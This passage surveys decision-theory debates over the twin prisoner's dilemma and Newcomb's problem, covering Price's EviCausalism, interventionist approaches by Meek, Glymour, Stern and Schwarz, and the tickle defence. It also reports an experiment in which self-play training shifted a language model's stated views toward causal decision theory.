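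A causal theorist can accept all of these probabilities and still recommend defecting. Neal imagines would-be embezzlers from groups with different rates of cooperation, each facing the dilemma with a partner from their own group. Cooperators may do better on average because more of them come from cooperative groups. But within any one group, cooperators end up $1,000 worse off than defectors, and nobody controls which group they belong to. In the language model's case, p corresponds to the group. Neal suggests that our discomfort with this conclusion is a moral intuition, a reluctance to accept that the players care only about themselves.

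### Training a model on games against itself

In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether training on such games could change a model's views on decision theory. They wrote 32 prompts for Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each prompt described a one-round dilemma against another instance of the same model with the same prompt. In one, two vendors each choose to "hold" or "slash". The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

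At each step of training, Kimi produced sixteen answers to a prompt. The researchers graded each answer by the average points it would earn against the other fifteen. They reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it.

This method favours defecting whenever a group contains both kinds of answer. In a large group where 90 percent of answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores an average of 0.8 points and a defecting one 1.8, while the average across all answers is 0.9. Training therefore makes defecting more common, even though the overall average falls to 0 once every answer defects. Each comparison holds the other answers in the group fixed, as CDT does. But training also changes the weights that all future copies share, so it has an ordinary causal effect on p. A causal theorist who could set the weights for future games, and wanted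 the copies to score well, would make them cooperate.

After 70 training steps, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before training. Before training, most of its support for other theories was for FDT and its relatives, not EDT. The researchers also asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

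The researchers also used a 2024 benchmark by Oesterheld and colleagues. It includes 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, and each answer can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only and two moved the other way, a net shift of about 32 percent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only three of the 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or games with several players, so the change had spread beyond the kind of game used in training.

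The experiment is evidence about how training can affect a model's opinions, not about whether those opinions are correct. The researchers stress that they designed a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that resemble the twin dilemma so closely. More general training with several agents might push a model towards CDT more weakly, but there could be far more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice, and say that training a model directly towards other views might easily override it.

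## The case that this dependence is causation

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that if your choice really is evidence for an outcome, from your own standpoint as you decide, then it causes that outcome. He explains causation in terms of evidence, rather than treating the two as rival guides to action, and calls his proposal EviCausalism. On this view, event B causally depends on act A if and only if an expert advising someone who is deciding whether to do A would treat A as changing the probability of B.

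The expert has all the evidence you could ideally have and knows how strongly each piece supports any conclusion, so your mistakes about evidence don't create causes. She also takes your point of view as you decide, not that of an onlooker trying to predict you.

Price's definition covers twins, though his examples involve predictors and coins. Suppose the expert agrees that your twin's choice has a 0.9 chance of matching yours, whichever you choose. Your twin's choice then causally depends on yours, and CDT must take that into account. Lewis considered only the hypotheses that the other player will cooperate whatever you do or defect whatever you do. You would replace these with "my twin will do as I do" (probability 0.9) and "my twin will do the opposite" (probability 0.1). Cooperating is then worth $900,000 under CDT and defecting $101,000, as under EDT. A causal theorist could cooperate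 without supposing, as FDT requires, that a function had a different output.

### Chance and crystal balls

Price argues for this view by analogy with chance, the objective probability of an event such as a fair coin landing heads. Lewis thought that something counts as chance only if knowing about it should guide your confidence. If you know that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, you should be 50 percent confident of heads. Lewis called this rule the Principal Principle, but he allowed exceptions. If a reliable crystal ball shows the coin landing tails, you should expect tails, even though the coin is fair.

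The philosopher Ned Hall proposed removing the exception. He argues that our confidence in a prediction should match its chance given all our evidence. Once the crystal ball has shown tails, the chance of tails given that evidence is high. Lewis and Hall describe the coin differently, but they would place the same bets. Both disagree with an imaginary hardliner who trusts the crystal ball but still accepts an even bet on heads because the coin is fair.

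Price thinks we have the same options with causation as with chance. We can follow Hall's example and say that causation works strangely in Newcomb's problem, so that taking only the closed box causes the predictor to have filled it. CDT then recommends taking that box alone. Or we can follow Lewis's example, keep the ordinary notion of a cause, and admit that CDT has exceptions. Either way, the rational choice is to take one box. People who take both boxes keep the ordinary notion and admit no exceptions, which Price compares to the hardliner's position on chance. Since Lewis would take both boxes, Price sees a tension between Lewis's views on chance and on causation.

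Price illustrates the tension with a game called Chewcomb, short for "chancy Newcomb". You can bet on a fair coin, and a correct bet pays $100 on heads or $50 on tails. Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. But Satan, who has a crystal ball, truthfully tells you that the coin lands tails on about 99 percent of the occasions when you bet. Betting on heads is now worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50, so under Lewis's exception for crystal balls you should bet on tails. Price then adds the option of not betting. Now you learn from Satan only how the coin will probably land if you bet, and Lewis designed his version of CDT to ignore what you would learn from your own act. Price concludes that under Lewis's theory you should now bet on heads, so adding a pointless option reverses the advice.

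That conclusion is too quick. Hardly anyone would refuse a free bet, so you can be almost certain that you will bet, and therefore that the coin will land tails. Lewis's formula uses that unconditional probability, so it favours tails as long as you think you are more than about 34 percent likely to bet. Price could reply that people have no probabilities for their own acts while they are still deciding, but other philosophers dispute this.

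Lewis was also less confident about such cases than the comparison suggests. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) quote a letter he wrote in 1982 about someone who knows, from reliable news of the future, that he will survive a battle. Armour would greatly increase his chances of surviving but would leave him a pauper, and he can't tell from the news whether he bought any. Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether it is rational to buy the armour.

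### A coin that agrees with your choice

In a variant called Boxy Chewcomb, the news from the crystal ball differs between your options. You can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box will contain a million dollars tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99 percent of people who take one box and heads for 99 percent of people who take both. The evidential values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

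A causal theorist will want to take both boxes, because picking up a box doesn't influence a fair coin. Price argues that on Hall's view of chance, it does. The chance of tails is 99 percent given that you take one box and 1 percent given that you take both. You decide which of these conditions holds, so you can raise the chance of tails, and raising the chance of an event is ordinarily a sign of causing it. Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs and probabilities, so Price treats it the same way and accepts that your choice would then affect what the predictor did earlier.

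This argument works only if we adopt Hall's view of chance. A causal theorist can keep Lewis's view and still explain why she follows Satan's tip in the first game but not in Boxy Chewcomb. In the first game, she expects tails before picking a side, and just as strongly whichever side she picks. In Boxy Chewcomb, the tip favours tails only on the supposition that she takes one box. She ignores evidence of that kind in every other decision, so she is consistent in ignoring it here.

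Bourne and Caddick Bourne think she could even adopt the hardliner's position on chance. She would look absurd betting on heads after a trustworthy source had told her to expect tails, but they argue that a rational choice can look absurd. Causal theorists don't have to go that far if they can distinguish the two games, and few will want to.

### Saying "Click!" to the post

Michael Dummett defended a similar idea in 1954. He imagined finding that an envelope never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening it. If this went on for months and he could find no ordinary explanation, he thought it would be rational to say "Click!" to avoid bills, even though the sender had posted the letter the day before. He called this "quasi-causation" rather than causation because he thought a cause must start a process that leads to its effect. Leslie uses a similar term for his influence on his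 double. By 1964 Dummett had dropped the prefix, but he still thought acting for the sake of a past event could make sense.

*"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) turns this into a Newcomb problem by charging Dummett twopence for each "Click!". It uses the case to pose a dilemma for causal theorists. Suppose two people disagree about whether saying "Click!" causes the envelope to contain no bill. Until they settle that, they can't use CDT to decide whether to pay.

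A causal theorist could settle whether this dependence is causation with a criterion that doesn't mention rational action, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. She would then have to explain why someone who wants fewer bills should care about that rule. Or she could define a cause as something it is rational to use as a means to an end. But then she would need to know whether paying is rational before she could identify the causes, so she couldn't use CDT to find out.

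She might appeal instead to the counterfactual that if Dummett had kept quiet, the envelope still wouldn't have contained a bill, and he would have saved twopence. Price and Liu reply that this counterfactual is also in dispute, since someone who thinks that saying "Click!" works will say that the sender would otherwise have sent him a bill. Price uses the same reply to strengthen the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Evidential theorists usually concede that a person who took one box would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both, but Price says she would have been almost a million dollars poorer.

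Bourne and Caddick Bourne think this reply makes no difference to the debate. Causal theorists have always denied that they would have been richer if they had taken one box, and their opponents haven't found that persuasive either. The dilemma also applies more widely than Price and Liu suggest. A causal theorist can say that she cares about causes because she wants to change what happens, not just learn about it. Price and Liu can fairly object that "change" is a causal word. But an evidential theorist asked why evidence should guide his choices can only point out that people who follow it tend to end up richer, and Lewis denied that this makes them rational.

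Dummett's example also differs from the twin case because he assumed that he had no ordinary causal explanation for the missing bills, whereas the twins' shared reasoning explains why their choices match. Suppose Dummett discovered that he unconsciously recognised his friends' handwriting, and that only their letters made him feel like saying "Click!". He would still find no bills in the envelopes he had clicked at, but he would have no reason to start paying to click at the others.

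### Is this only a new use of the word?

An obvious objection is that Price has changed the meaning of "cause" without addressing the original disagreement. In a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, a 2018 collection edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow points out that the problem Price and Liu discuss is not a Newcomb problem under definitions that require CDT and EDT to disagree. The twin prisoner's dilemma raises the same difficulty, because the case is defined so that neither player can affect the other.

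Price answers that his opponents can reserve "cause" for ordinary physical influence, as long as they stop using causes in that sense to determine what is rational in the unusual cases. Similarly, someone writing a twin story can stipulate that no signal passes between the players. Price and Liu would say that this rules out causation only in the sense the writer prefers, and leaves open whether causation in that sense should guide the choice.

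This makes the disagreement clearer, but it gives nobody a new reason to cooperate. A causal theorist who adopted Price's vocabulary could restate her old view by saying that only causes that involve physical influence matter.

Price argues that the connection between causation and rational choice isn't arbitrary. Adapting Lewis's demand about chance, he says that nobody should call something causation without showing how knowledge of it could guide deliberation. He thinks causal theorists have failed to show this, and that his own account builds in the connection. But he also says that the demand applies only to normal cases, because otherwise Lewis's own notion of chance would fail the corresponding test. A causal theorist could therefore meet the demand by explaining why causes are a good guide in ordinary life, which would leave open what to do about crystal balls or twins.

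### Chocolate and migraine

Medical cases are a more direct threat, because they seem to show that an act can be evidence for an outcome without causing it. *Egan and Agents* discusses an example from Price's earlier work, in which chocolate replaces cigarettes in Fisher's hypothesis. Eating chocolate doesn't cause migraines, but the physical state that leads to them also makes people eat chocolate. It would be ridiculous to say that someone can prevent this state by refusing chocolate.

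Price agrees, but he denies that refusing would be good evidence that she is not in this state. Many people who don't eat chocolate never wanted any. Someone who wants it and refuses only to avoid a bad sign belongs to a different group, and she has no reason to think her group gets fewer migraines. This is close to the tickle defence. Price says anyone who gives up chocolate for this reason has made a mistake about probability, and that knowing the causes protects her from it. Similarly, hearing that the animal in the bushes is dangerous is often more useful than hearing about its teeth and claws and having to work out the danger.

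*Egan and Agents* objects that this defence gives bad advice in Andy Egan's psychopath case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is fairly sure he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it seems irrational. But if Paul must treat his choice as unconnected with his existing character, pressing is no evidence that he is a psychopath, so he should press it. Ordinary CDT has the same problem, so the case doesn't favour CDT over EviCausalism. It does suggest, though, that Price's reconciliation of CDT and EDT loses some of EDT's better advice.

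### Time, processes and mutual causes

Another objection is that causes come before their effects and produce them through some process, as Dummett held in 1954. Price regards these features as familiar signs of causation that normally go together with usefulness to someone making a decision. In Newcomb's problem, the order of events suggests that you can't affect the closed box, but the evidence suggests that you can. Price thinks the problem is so hard because both are ordinary grounds for judging what causes what.

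A critic might also ask whether there were causes before there were agents. Price says there were, just as there were chances before any creature had degrees of confidence. He claims that we can't explain what causation is without mentioning decisions, but that causes can exist without anyone to make decisions.

If the twins choose at the same moment, the causation doesn't have to run backwards in time, but it would have to run in both directions, since your twin can treat their choice as evidence for yours. Leslie accepts this mutual dependence but doesn't claim it is true causation. It is harder for Price to accept, because we normally expect a cause to help explain its effect, and two choices can't each explain the other.

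### Assigning the choice at random

Price needs a way to identify which evidential links count as causal without relying on causal claims that his opponents dispute. He proposes assigning people at random to take one box or both. If those assigned to take one box still end up richer, the choice causes the outcome in his sense. If they don't, someone deciding freely should not have treated the choice as evidence, and EviCausalism agrees with ordinary CDT.

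With Fisher's smoking gene, people randomly assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as people assigned to smoke, so abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. In Newcomb's problem, the result of random assignment depends on how the predictor works. A seer who foresees the assignment will fill the box for people assigned to take it alone, so they will end up richer than people assigned to take both. A predictor who relies on ordinary knowledge of people can't foresee the assignment, so people assigned to take both boxes will do better on average. Price accepts that taking both boxes is rational with this ordinary kind of predictor.

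The random assignment stands in for a free choice. Price, following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, thinks that while you are deciding, you treat your act as if nothing earlier had caused it. A correlation that exists only because of your act's earlier causes should therefore disappear from your calculation.

For the twins whose shared reasoning makes their choices match nine times in ten, it matters whether the random assignment comes before or after the copying. The experimenter could copy you and then randomly assign your choice, or could randomly assign you reasoning that favours one option and then copy you.

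| What the experimenter assigns at random | How often the choices match | Average if assigned to cooperate | Average if assigned to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Your choice, after the copying** | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| **Your reasoning, before the copying** | 90% | About $947,000 | About $54,000 |

In the first row, your twin keeps the old reasoning and cooperates half the time, whatever the experimenter assigns to you, and the averages equal CDT's values. In the second row, the copy inherits the assigned reasoning, and the averages equal FDT's.

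In the second row, an ordinary causal process runs from the assignment, through the copying, to what your twin does, so the row doesn't show that your choice causes your twin's. Causal theorists already agree that you do better to become a cooperator before someone copies you. When you face the dilemma, the copying is over, so only the first row tests your choice. By Price's own test, the twins are therefore like the smoking gene, not the seer. His view that evidential dependence can be causation may be right, but if he keeps this test, he should recommend defecting.

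Copies who both let Carlsmith's simulated coin decide will still match, but the coin assigns both players' choices at once, so the match doesn't show that one choice influences the other. Price warns that an apparently random device may share a common cause with the outcome, and the two simulated coins certainly do. An engineer could run a better test by setting the choice in one computer and leaving the other alone, which would break the match.

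A defender of EviCausalism could give up the test and count any dependence as causal if it remains once the agent deliberates. The dependence between the twins' choices might then count as causal. But Price uses the test to guarantee that his view never recommends giving up smoking to avoid a gene. Without it, his only way to rule that out would be to show that smoking stops being evidence of the gene once the agent deliberates. He would then also have to show that one twin's choice remains evidence of the other's.

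Even then, the twins would have to meet a further condition, which Price takes from Dummett. You can't regard your choice as linked to something you could in principle find out before choosing, because you could then deliberately break the link. Price admits that this leaves a puzzle about the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Carlsmith's copies meet the condition if they choose at the same moment, because no signal, even at the speed of light, could tell you the other copy's choice before you made yours. A twin who chose an hour ago in the next town would not meet it, even if nobody tells you the result.

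## Whether a choice is an intervention

Price's test works because people who draw their choice by lot no longer choose for their usual reasons. Causal modellers call this an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. If your choice is an intervention, it seems to give you no evidence about the reasoning you share with your twin, and CDT's advice to defect seems to follow. But it isn't obvious that people intervene when they choose.

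### Cutting the arrows

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. He describes a substance whose users get a disease less often, but only because they also exercise more. Learning that a stranger takes it should make you more confident that she doesn't have the disease. But if researchers paid volunteers to take it, the volunteers would get the disease as often as people who took a placebo.

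A causal model consists of a causal graph and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. To apply the intervention do(A = a), you delete every arrow into A, set A to a, and leave all the other probabilities unchanged. This can change the probabilities of A's effects but not those of its causes.

For the twins, let R be what the shared reasoning favours, A your choice, and B the other player's choice. One arrow runs from R to A and another from R to B, so the probability of any combination is:

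P(R, A, B) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(B | R)

Deleting the arrow into A removes the middle factor. Summing over what R might favour then gives two different probabilities that the other player cooperates:

- P(B = cooperate | A = cooperate) = Σ P(B = cooperate | R) × P(R | A = cooperate)
- P(B = cooperate | do(A = cooperate)) = Σ P(B = cooperate | R) × P(R)

The formulas differ only in how they weight R. Suppose again that R is equally likely to favour either option and that each player acts on it 94.7 percent of the time. The first probability is 0.947 × 0.947 + 0.053 × 0.053, or about 0.9. The second is 0.947 × 0.5 + 0.053 × 0.5, or 0.5. Your choice and the other player's were correlated only because R influenced both, so cutting one of R's arrows removes the whole correlation.

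### Two machines running one program

The same operation works when nothing is random. Suppose an engineer writes a program that outputs "defect", copies it onto two machines, and gives both machines the same input. She could make the first machine cooperate in several ways:

| What the engineer does | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes nothing** | Defects | Defects |
| **Overwrites the first machine's output** | Cooperates | Defects |
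| **Edits the first machine's program after copying** | Cooperates | Defects |
| **Edits the program before copying** | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Now suppose you haven't read the program and think it equally likely to output either answer. If you see the first machine cooperate on its own, you can be certain that the second will too. If you see the engineer overwrite the first machine's output with "cooperate", you should still be only 50 percent confident that the second will cooperate.

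Setting the first machine's output doesn't affect the second machine, but setting the program affects both if the engineer does it before copying. Someone who asks what would happen if the first machine did something different hasn't said whether to change the output or the program.

*Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this point to agents that use Pearl's method to evaluate their own options. The method calculates the result of setting a variable, but the agent's designer must decide which variable stands for the agent's choice. An agent that sets its action takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between its inputs and outputs, takes one box, because the predictor has scanned that circuitry. A third design sets the output of the abstract algorithm the agent runs, as in FDT.

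The second design cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma only if its internal workings physically cause the other player to cooperate. It would therefore defect against a twin once the copying was over, or if someone had copied both players from a third machine.

When one of the machines decides for itself, it runs as in the first row of the table, and nobody overwrites its output or edits its program. Having a choice therefore doesn't by itself make you like the engineer, though deciding could still count as an intervention for other reasons.

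### One formula, two events to condition on

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued that much of the dispute between CDT and EDT comes from the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action taken to bring it about. On their account, both sides could use Jeffrey's formula, the one that EDT uses, and would disagree only about whether performing an act counts as an intervention, and therefore about what to condition on.

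We can add a variable I to the twins' graph, with an arrow into A. It can make you cooperate, make you defect, or leave your choice to its usual causes. For I to be an intervention variable, nothing else in the graph may cause it, and it may affect the other variables only through A. The causal Markov condition, an axiom of causal modelling, says that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can provide any more information about it. It follows that I is independent of both R and B. Conditioning on an intervention to cooperate therefore leaves the other player's probability of cooperating at 0.5. Jeffrey's formula then gives the same values as CDT, whereas conditioning on the act itself gives the usual EDT values.

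The proposal is attractive because it replaces a dispute about rationality with a question about how choices come about. But Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, notes that Meek and Glymour take no stand on whether agents should think of themselves as intervening. The twins don't know which calculation to use until they settle that question.

A twin has good reason to doubt that she is intervening. If choices match nine times in ten even among people who deliberate carefully, then careful deliberation doesn't usually make a choice independent of the shared reasoning. In *The Chances of Choices* (2024), Stern similarly argues that in Newcomb's problem you have no reason to regard yourself as an exception to the predictor's record. He also says that someone who takes both boxes could reply that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the model, and that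 standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices. She would then be confident that she wasn't intervening, but would choose as if she were.

If the twins accept this reply, they ignore almost everything at stake. Cooperating is worth $799,000 more than defecting if you aren't intervening and $1,000 less if you are. If you weight these differences by how likely you think each case is, cooperating is worth more on average unless you are more than 99.875 percent sure that you are intervening. This average is only a rough guide, because a choice might be independent of some of its usual causes and not others. A causal theorist can refuse to take the average, but she then needs an argument that the case in which you aren't intervening doesn't matter, and a definition of "genuine choice" won't provide one.

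### Schwarz's three problems

Schwarz thinks Meek and Glymour's proposal fails for three reasons. One is that you may be unable to intervene on your choice. In a causal model, an intervention on your choice needs a cause that the other variables don't determine. Suppose a predictor sometimes makes mistakes, but only because she has incomplete information about the causes of your choice. Those causes could still determine your choice completely, in which case you couldn't intervene.

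Schwarz insists that you would still have a real choice. Robots face decisions even if their programs and inputs determine what they do, and many people study decision theory because they want to build such agents. A decision theory shouldn't assume that an agent's choices have no earlier causes.

Twins could easily be in this position. Suppose your twin's choice differs from yours 10 percent of the time, only because of errors in copying you. Your program then completely determines your choice, so you can't intervene on that choice, but your twin still matches you 90 percent of the time. On Meek and Glymour's proposal, you would condition on the act and cooperate, as would Carlsmith's deterministic copies.

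Even when interventions are possible, you may not control them. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in your muscles sometimes make you take one box. These fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense, because they are independent of the disposition that the predictor relied on, but they don't respond to your beliefs or desires. If they are the only interventions, conditioning on do(one box) amounts to conditioning on a muscle twitch.

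The twins who act on their shared reasoning 94.7 percent of the time may have the same problem. Suppose a disturbance takes over your hand about 10.6 percent of the time, and is equally likely to make you cooperate or defect. Half of the time it moves your hand the way your reasoning would have, so you still act in line with your reasoning 94.7 percent of the time. When the disturbance takes over, the other player cooperates half the time whatever your hand does. CDT's values of $500,000 and $501,000 are your average winnings in only those cases. They are a strange basis for deciding, because those are the cases where your decision doesn't control your hand.

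Schwarz's remaining problem comes from Stern, who pointed out that when you are unsure which causal model is true, even a genuine intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect. Schwarz gives the numbers for a case like Fisher's smoking gene, and the same numbers apply to the twins.

Suppose you are certain that you are intervening, but you can't tell which of two models is correct. According to the first, you have a 0.9 chance of intervening to cooperate and the other player has a 0.9 chance of cooperating. According to the second, both chances are 0.1. In each model the two choices are independent, and you think the models are equally likely. The calculation then has three steps:

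1. Before you choose, the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
2. If you intervene to cooperate, the probability of the first model rises to (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9.
3. The probability that the other player cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

So your intervention raises the probability that the other player cooperates from 0.5 to 0.82 without affecting that player. If your only alternative is to intervene to defect, doing so lowers the probability to 0.18. By Jeffrey's formula, cooperating is then worth $820,000 and defecting $181,000. A twin who was certain that her choice was an intervention would still cooperate, which treating choices as interventions was supposed to prevent.

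The reasoning that produces the 0.82 is sound. Stern shows this with two meteorologists who forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai for the same day. One puts both chances at 0.8 and the other puts both at 0.4. You know that one of them is right but have no idea which. Both treat the two events as independent, and you are sure that neither event influences the other. At first you should be 60 percent confident of bad air in Shanghai. If you then see rain in New Orleans, you should put more trust in the forecaster who gave the higher chances, which raises your confidence to about 67 percent. The causal Markov condition constrains the chances within each forecast, but it doesn't constrain your beliefs when you are unsure which forecast to trust.

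### Holding the causal models fixed

Stern responded in 2017 by combining interventions with Lewis's dependency hypotheses. His version treats each causal model, including its chances, as a dependency hypothesis K. You calculate what an intervention would lead to according to each model, and then average the results using your present confidence in the models:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(O | do(A), K) × u(O)

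Here O stands for an outcome and u(O) for its value. Your act no longer counts as evidence for one model over another, because the formula keeps P(K) fixed. In the example with two models, the other player's probability of cooperating stays at 0.5, so you should defect. This solves Schwarz's last problem but not the other two, since the formula still requires an intervention that is available and under your control.

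In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern looks for a way to keep Jeffrey's formula instead. He proves that the unwanted correlation can't arise if every model you consider gives your intervention the same chance. In that case, intervening doesn't favour any of the models. One way to guarantee this is to say that a choice is genuine only if all your options have equal chances just before you choose. A weaker requirement is that you already know what the chances are. (The weaker one doesn't solve the problem if you have evidence about the effects of your choice.)

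Under the stronger requirement, the twins would defect, but many of them would not have a genuine choice. When the twins' shared reasoning strongly favours one option, the options have unequal chances, so the requirement isn't met. Stern admits that the requirement may be naive. If it is false, he thinks that could be the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

Schwarz first concluded that dependency hypotheses make interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box is empty under one hypothesis and contains a million dollars under another. If you hold your confidence in each hypothesis fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whether you condition on an intervention or on the ordinary act. For the twins, this method is just Lewis's 1981 formula, by which they should defect. It also avoids all three problems, because it doesn't require deciding whether a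 choice is an intervention.

In a follow-up post, *IDT again*, Schwarz says a conversation with Stern convinced him that this was too simple. Standard causal models don't allow an arrow that makes no difference to any probability. But if one hypothesis gives the closed box a 100 percent chance of being empty, the arrow from the prediction to the box makes no difference in that model. The same problem arises with the twins. If one hypothesis makes the other player certain to cooperate, their choice no longer depends on the result of the shared reasoning, so the arrow between the two makes no difference either.

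You could keep the arrow by using a single model in which the shared reasoning influences both choices and the matching rate is 0.9. But then there is no second hypothesis to hold fixed, and the recommendation again depends on whether your choice is an intervention. Schwarz argues that your choice can hardly be an intervention in Newcomb's problem, because you should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever you decide. He concludes that even Stern's theory recommends acting on mere correlations in such problems. Acting on the correlation between the twins' choices means cooperating.

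A causal theorist can still use Lewis's formula, since Lewis never required dependency hypotheses to be standard causal models. But she can't then claim that causal modelling proves her advice right. The twins' graph shows that neither choice causes the other, but it doesn't show that you should hold the other player's choice fixed when you decide.

### Crystal balls and time machines

Causal decision theorists usually assume that you have no evidence about the effects of your choice before you make it. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Christopher Hitchcock (2015) extends Meek and Glymour's approach to cases in which you have such evidence from a crystal ball or a time traveller.

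In one such case, smoking causes lung cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. You enjoy smoking, and a reliable oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Under some versions of CDT, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would raise your chance of cancer. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* explains how Hitchcock avoids this conclusion. You first suppose that you intervene to smoke, and only then take the oracle's news into account. Once you know that your lungs will blacken, smoking is no further evidence of cancer, so you may as well smoke.

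Hitchcock treats a time-travel example by Egan in a similar way. You have a time machine and know from historical records that the Library of Alexandria burned down. You could send back fire engines to save it, or go back yourself and steal one book before the fire. Egan thinks you should steal the book, because you know that the whole library didn't survive but can't rule out that one volume did. Hitchcock's model has three possible outcomes: no books survive, one does, or all do.

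The order of the two steps matters. Gallow points out in *Decision and foreknowledge* that orthodox CDT uses the reverse order. You first update on all your evidence, then suppose the act while holding fixed what it can't affect. In his example, Santa has put a toy in either your present or your sister's, and a lump of coal in the other. You have a sticker to put on one present, and an oracle tells you that the one you choose will contain the toy. Under Hitchcock's rule, you should put the sticker on your own present, because if you suppose that you do and then add the oracle's news, you are certain to have the toy. Gallow thinks a causal theorist should be indifferent, because the sticker can't change what Santa put in the presents.

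Stern also thinks that Hitchcock's rule departs from causal reasoning. In a case he credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will choose one of a thousand houses at random and break down its door. Your crystal ball shows that your door will be down tomorrow morning. If you kick it down yourself, the probability that the burglar chose your house falls to about one in a thousand. Hitchcock's rule therefore gives you a reason to kick down your door, although doing so has no influence on the burglar. Stern's solution is to condition on an intervention that brings down the door, instead of on the door's being down. This treats the door's being down as unrelated to you or the burglar, so you no longer have a reason to kick it.

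Hitchcock's rule gives ordinary twins no new reason to cooperate, because they have no information from the future. Now suppose an oracle who has seen both players' choices tells you that they match. Under Hitchcock's rule, you first suppose that you intervene to cooperate and then condition on the oracle's report, which makes it certain that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is therefore worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. Under orthodox CDT, you first condition on the report and then hold the other player's choice fixed, so defecting is still worth $1,000 more.

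Carlsmith's copies are just as certain that their choices will match, but they know it from how the authorities made them rather than from someone who has seen the result. If they treat their choices as interventions, they suppose that the link between how they were made and what they choose is broken, so under Hitchcock's rule they should defect. Two pairs of players who are equally certain of matching would then get opposite advice because of how they became certain. Gallow argues that causal theorists should give the same advice whether the apparent control comes from reliable prediction or from reliable foresight, which here means defecting in both cases. An evidential theorist would also treat the pairs alike, but would cooperate in both cases.

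## Whether your choice is still evidence once you know your own mind

Your choice could also stop being evidence about the other player because you already know everything you could learn from it. Around 1980, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used this idea to argue that EDT recommends the same choice as CDT for a sufficiently self-aware agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Terry Horgan with a similar point. If they are right, EDT recommends that twins defect.

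Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with an imaginary version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose you feel a tickle in your left little finger exactly when the closed box contains the million. Once you know whether you feel the tickle, choosing one box is no further evidence about the money, so EDT recommends taking both.

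### What a craving has already told you

In Fisher's smoking gene example, smoking is a warning sign only for someone who doesn't know which version of the gene she has. *Decision* shows that if she does know, her risk of cancer is 0.2 with the bad version and 0.01 with the good one, whether or not she smokes. In other words, knowing the gene screens off smoking from cancer.

Few people know their genes, but Eells thought that rational agents know something that does the same job. His argument has four steps:

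1. A common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires.
2. By the time she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
3. Given that knowledge, her choice tells her nothing more about the common cause.
4. So her choice tells her nothing more about the common cause's other effects.

The conclusion is that P(S | A and T) = P(S | T), where T is the agent's knowledge of her beliefs and desires, A is her act and S is the state she cares about. EDT then gives each state the same weight whichever act she considers, as CDT does.

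For the twins who each act on their shared reasoning about 94.7 percent of the time, the table shows what happens if, before you choose, you learn which option that reasoning supports.

| What you know about the shared reasoning | Chance that the other cooperates if you cooperate | Chance that the other cooperates if you defect | Value of cooperating under EDT | Value of defecting under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
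| **Nothing** | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| **It favours cooperating** | 0.947 | 0.947 | About $947,000 | About $948,000 |
| **It favours defecting** | 0.053 | 0.053 | About $53,000 | About $54,000 |

In the last two rows the correlation has gone, and EDT favours defecting by the same $1,000 as CDT.

### Agents who can't see everything that moves them

Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis says that such a person could still face a Newcomb problem if something besides her beliefs and desires influenced her choice, or if she couldn't tell how strong those beliefs and desires were. A twin in that position stays in the first row of the table, where EDT and CDT disagree. *Decision Theory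 Without Luminosity* adds that real agents are sometimes uncertain about their own credences and utilities.

Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since an agent must identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships to apply it. He thinks we should compare the best version of each theory and ask separately how well people can follow each one. That is fair, but it leaves Lewis's partly rational agent with conflicting advice.

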